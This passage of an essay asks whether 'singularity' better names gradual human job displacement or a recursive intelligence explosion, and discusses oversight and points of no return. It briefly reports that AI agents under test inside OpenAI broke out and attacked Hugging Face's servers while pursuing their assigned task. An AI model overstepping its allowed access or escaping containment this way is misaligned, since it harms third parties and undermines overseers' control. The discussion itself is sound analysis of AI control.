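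There seems to be no general index of human influence over decisions, though content moderation is a partial exception. European Union law requires online platforms to give a reason whenever they remove or restrict a user's post, and to state whether they used automation to decide. All but the smallest platforms must send these statements to a public database. Governments could require similar records of decisions on loans, job applications and welfare claims.

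Even good records would not show whether a loan officer evaluates the program's recommendations or just signs them. A bank could count how often its officers overrule the program, but a low number might mean either that they weren't paying attention or that the program was usually right. A better test would be to slip in some clearly wrong recommendations and see how many the officers catch. If they caught 5 out of 100, their approval would add very little, whatever the official records showed.

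Nobody measures how much output would stop if people stopped working, either, although strikes test this unintentionally on a small scale. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers, whose demands included limits on automation, went on strike for three days and closed ports from Maine to Texas. A strike of the same size at a highly automated port might delay only a few ships. If statistical offices recorded how much output each strike stopped, across many industries and over several decades, the record would show whether employers still need the people they employ. These offices already count strikes and the working days lost to them, so they would only need to add the lost output.

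## How the two accounts fit together, and which deserves the name

AI research is one of the jobs that machines might take from people, and in that case the two accounts describe the same event. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that an AI system able to develop its own successor would start a process of recursive self-improvement. In terms of jobs, the same event would be the end of human work in one small profession.

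Replacing AI researchers with software affects how fast people lose other jobs, because the software might get better as a result. It doesn't get better when a company uses it to replace a translator.

### The last tasks

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to whatever research people still do. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI instantly does what used to be 80 days' work. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes five times as fast. In general, if a fraction f of the research time becomes instantaneous and the rest keeps human speed, the speed-up is

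1/(1 − f)

| Share of research time automated | Days left | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

If a company automated one more day's work every month, research would be five times as fast after six years and eight months. It would be 100 times as fast 19 months later, and the last human task would disappear the month after that. People's share of the work would fall in a straight line the whole time, but most of the acceleration would come at the end. (At present the limit is low. Even if the 26% of its AI research that Anthropic says Claude leads took no time at all, the speed-up would be about 1.35.)

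When 99% of AI research is automated, people do only a hundredth of the work they originally did, but no project gets finished without them. They have lost nearly all their relevance if it is measured by their share of the work. If it is measured by how much would stop without them, they remain fully relevant until the last task is automated, and then lose all their relevance at once.

The jump at the end is this large only if the machines are extremely fast. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people, instead of instantly, automating the last 5% raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 10, an increase of less than half. If AI is a thousand times as fast, the same step raises the speed-up from about 20 to 1,000. Training runs and experiments count as machine time here, so a company that waits weeks for its experiments is closer to the slower case.

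The formula also holds only if nobody can substitute one task for another or reorganize the work. Suppose people spend five of the 100 days choosing which of thirty ideas to test, because AI has poor judgment about ideas. If tests become fast and cheap enough, the company can skip the choice and test all thirty. The human task then disappears, although no machine has learned to do it, and the project goes faster than the formula allows. But the work left to people can also grow. If AI writes so much code that five days of checking become fifty, the speed-up is 2 instead of 20.

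### Which comes first

An intelligence explosion could come before most displacement. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a group of forecasters expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. In the group's scenario *AI 2027*, a superintelligence develops "in relative isolation in a research lab", as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes it. Most people might still have their jobs when it appeared, so employment figures would give little warning. Displacement would follow, but it might be slow because companies would have to redesign how they work and, as Axios points out, workers would have to decide when to trust the new systems.

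A good reason to expect this order is that AI researchers do most of their work on computers, they work for the companies that make the AI, and no law reserves their tasks for people. A hospital that wants to automate nursing has none of these advantages.

Displacement could also come first and help cause an explosion. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman imagined people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. The robots would then dig minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centers. Miners and drivers would lose their jobs before the explosion, and the machines that replaced them would remove some of the bottlenecks that could delay it.

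The economist William Nordhaus reasoned in 2015 that any singularity would have to follow a period of faster automation and rising productivity. Looking for those signs makes sense if an explosion depends on robots and factories, but it is less useful if the explosion needs only better software, because a laboratory could go through most of it before national statistics showed any change.

Displacement needn't lead to an explosion. If the returns to AI research fell sharply, machines would stop getting much more capable, but those already built could keep getting cheaper. Employers would go on adopting them for years.

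### "Normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect neither an explosion nor a general loss of human control. The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. They deny that any threshold of capability leads to sudden effects on society. Stephens, in a post also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes them calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

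Their main reason is that a new method has to go through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use programming as an example. Researchers invent language models, a company builds a code editor around one, and a few individuals start making simple apps with it. Much later, people's habits change, and software made for one person becomes ordinary. Progress at each stage also depends on what people learn at later ones. Engineers had to test self-driving cars on real roads to find out what was wrong with them, and Waymo's have been in development for about 20 years.

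*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people's jobs will consist more and more of directing and overseeing AI. In that future, the human share of cognitive work could therefore fall a long way while people still made the important decisions.

Employment so far gives them some support. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that radiologists once seemed easy to replace, but their numbers and pay have risen. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that AI still couldn't do any job from 2022 from start to finish, not even a translator's. But employers can cut jobs without automating all of a job's work, as the ten hotels sharing one night porter show.

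The two sides disagree less about timing than the essays' titles suggest. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, reports on a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Both thought artificial general intelligence would not arrive overnight, and Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slow path was plausible. They differ mostly about what self-improvement would do. The AI Futures Project expects it to produce models so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do would no longer matter. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* holds that even then society could still shape the effects in many ways, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it.

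That last claim is convincing for hospitals but much less so for AI companies. A company that uses its own model for its own research goes through very few of the stages and doesn't have to persuade any customers.

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is also hard to reconcile with it, because the agents that attacked the company's servers were taking a test inside OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent a possible route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better barriers outside the model would have stopped the attack. That answer would fit their advice, but it would also mean that deployment begins inside the laboratory, where voters and regulators have much less influence.

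### What the executives mean

People who run AI companies now mostly use "the singularity" for something already under way. In his 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, ended a product presentation by saying that we were in the foothills of the singularity. In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he explained that he understood the word to mean "the era that we're in". In July, Altman declared that we were in the singularity and added that "this is the moment". Musk, replying to a post about recent advances and the Hugging Face breach, agreed that we were in it.

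These statements describe change at a similar pace to the displacement reading, but all three men judge it by what machines can do, and none of them mentions how much is left for people to do. Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects people to find new ones, partly because we care about other people and don't care much about machines. He describes something closer to a slow intelligence explosion in which people stay relevant.

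It is hard to say what would make some of these claims false. Altman wrote that progress is one smooth exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true of every exponential curve at every point. If capability doubles each year, then at any point it is 32 times higher than five years before and will grow 32 times again in the next five. Such a curve has no special stretch to call the singularity, and someone could have made the same announcement in any earlier year. Musk's reason, that AI is already superhuman at many things, has been true in a limited way since the first calculators.

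Hassabis's definition makes his claim true automatically, because it refers to the era we are already in. It also fits badly with the foothills metaphor, which suggests that the singularity is still ahead. He made a more substantial claim in an essay that July, estimating that the impact of AI could be "10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the rate. If we date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from 1760 to 1840, the AI transformation would take about eight years. He said only that this could happen, but people will be able to check whether it does.

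Altman also made a definite claim when he called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without help. The claim is reasonable, but it describes the weakest kind of feedback, which need not lead to the stronger kinds.

In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) asked Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, whether the breach proved Altman right. Jackson thought a singularity would require people to lose control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agents had crossed a boundary, he said, but they were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. This is a sensible test for a rebellion. But machines could displace people from nearly everything while doing only what their owners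 asked, and that would not be a singularity by Jackson's test.

All three executives also have something to sell. Hassabis made his remark after more than two hours of announcements, and he said that he and his colleagues had debated whether to include it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complained that Altman tries in parts of his essay to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Gradual change can still end badly, and Altman lists alignment as a problem people still have to solve.

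### Should displacement have the name?

The case for calling displacement the singularity is that it concerns what people stand to lose. Many ordinary machines that leave a taxi driver with no work and no influence affect her far more than a brilliant machine that never leaves its laboratory. The definition also doesn't require a superintelligent machine, and statisticians can track some of the shares it refers to.

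The computer designer Gordon Bell combined the two accounts in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report on the singularity. He described the singularity as the point at which computing holds all human knowledge and exceeds us in solving problems, "with the diminished need for humankind as we know it". However, he had trouble seeing the particular break points along the way.

The most obvious objection to calling the gradual account a singularity is that it has no break point. In a 2007 keynote, Brooks described the singularity as "a period, not an event". According to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), he meant something like a gradual spread of computing through human life. Szabo asked why anyone should then call it a singularity.

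It's a good question, but it also counts against the intelligence explosion. Physical limits would stop the growth before anything became infinite, and a takeoff that lasts several years is a period too. Naam drew the consistent conclusion in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the futurist George Dvorsky. He argued that the word means dividing by zero, so people who don't expect anything to become infinite should stop using it. Dvorsky had taken it to mean a blind spot, a future that nobody can foresee because machines will be more intelligent than we are. The two disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be, but Dvorsky also thought it was time to retire the word, since it describes what we don't know instead of what we do.

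Displacement doesn't require the superhuman minds that Vinge considered the essence of the singularity, but a world run by mediocre programs might not be much easier to forecast than one run by them. We can often guess what a company or a government will do because we know roughly what the people in it want, and this would help us less if machines made most of the decisions. Slow changes can be unpredictable too. Brooks pointed out that Parisians watching the first hot-air balloons had no way to anticipate aircraft noise. Still, this unpredictability increases gradually and has no particular starting date, so it doesn't justify calling displacement a singularity.

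The most serious objection is practical. Anyone who watches only for displacement could miss one company automating the last few tasks in AI research, because so few people do that work that the labour share could barely change. If one word covered both processes, people could easily mistake reassuring news about jobs for reassuring news about runaway machines.

### The point of no return

Gradual displacement could still contain a threshold, if at some point people can no longer reverse it. Suppose a city has 200 engineers who can run its power grid by hand, and it needs at least 60. Machines run the grid now, so nobody trains as a replacement, and 5% of the remaining engineers retire each year. After 23 years there are 61 left, and after 24 there are 58. The lights stay on that year, but the city can no longer switch the machines off and run the grid by hand.

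The loss isn't yet irreversible, because the remaining engineers could teach others. It becomes irreversible when nobody is left to teach, or when whoever controls the machines can stop the teaching. A whole economy would have thousands of these dates, one for each skill and industry, which seems to blur the threshold again. But the dates might fall closer together than the slow decline in skills would suggest, because industries depend on one another. Engineers need telephones to restart a grid, and telephone networks need electricity, so losing the ability to run one system by hand can mean losing several.

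This threshold fits Vinge's comparison with a black hole fairly well, because an event horizon is a point of no return as well as a limit on what outsiders can see. A traveler crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special. Altman began his 2025 essay by saying that we are already "past the event horizon". If he meant that people can no longer turn back, he contradicts himself later in the essay by asking society to decide what limits to set on the technology.

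The intelligence explosion has the better historical claim to the name, since Vinge's meaning is much closer to it than to displacement. Displacement by itself doesn't deserve the name, because a steady fall in a percentage is not singular in any useful sense. If the word has to mark something that matters to everybody, the best candidate is the point after which people can't take back control. An explosion might bring us there within weeks and displacement within decades, and either could involve more than one machine.

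An awkward consequence of this definition is that there would have been no singularity if Good's ultraintelligent machine stayed docile and people could always switch it off, however far its intelligence surpassed ours. Vinge would surely have objected. The point of no return is also hard to detect, but the city could find out whether it had passed that point by running the grid without the machines for one day every year.
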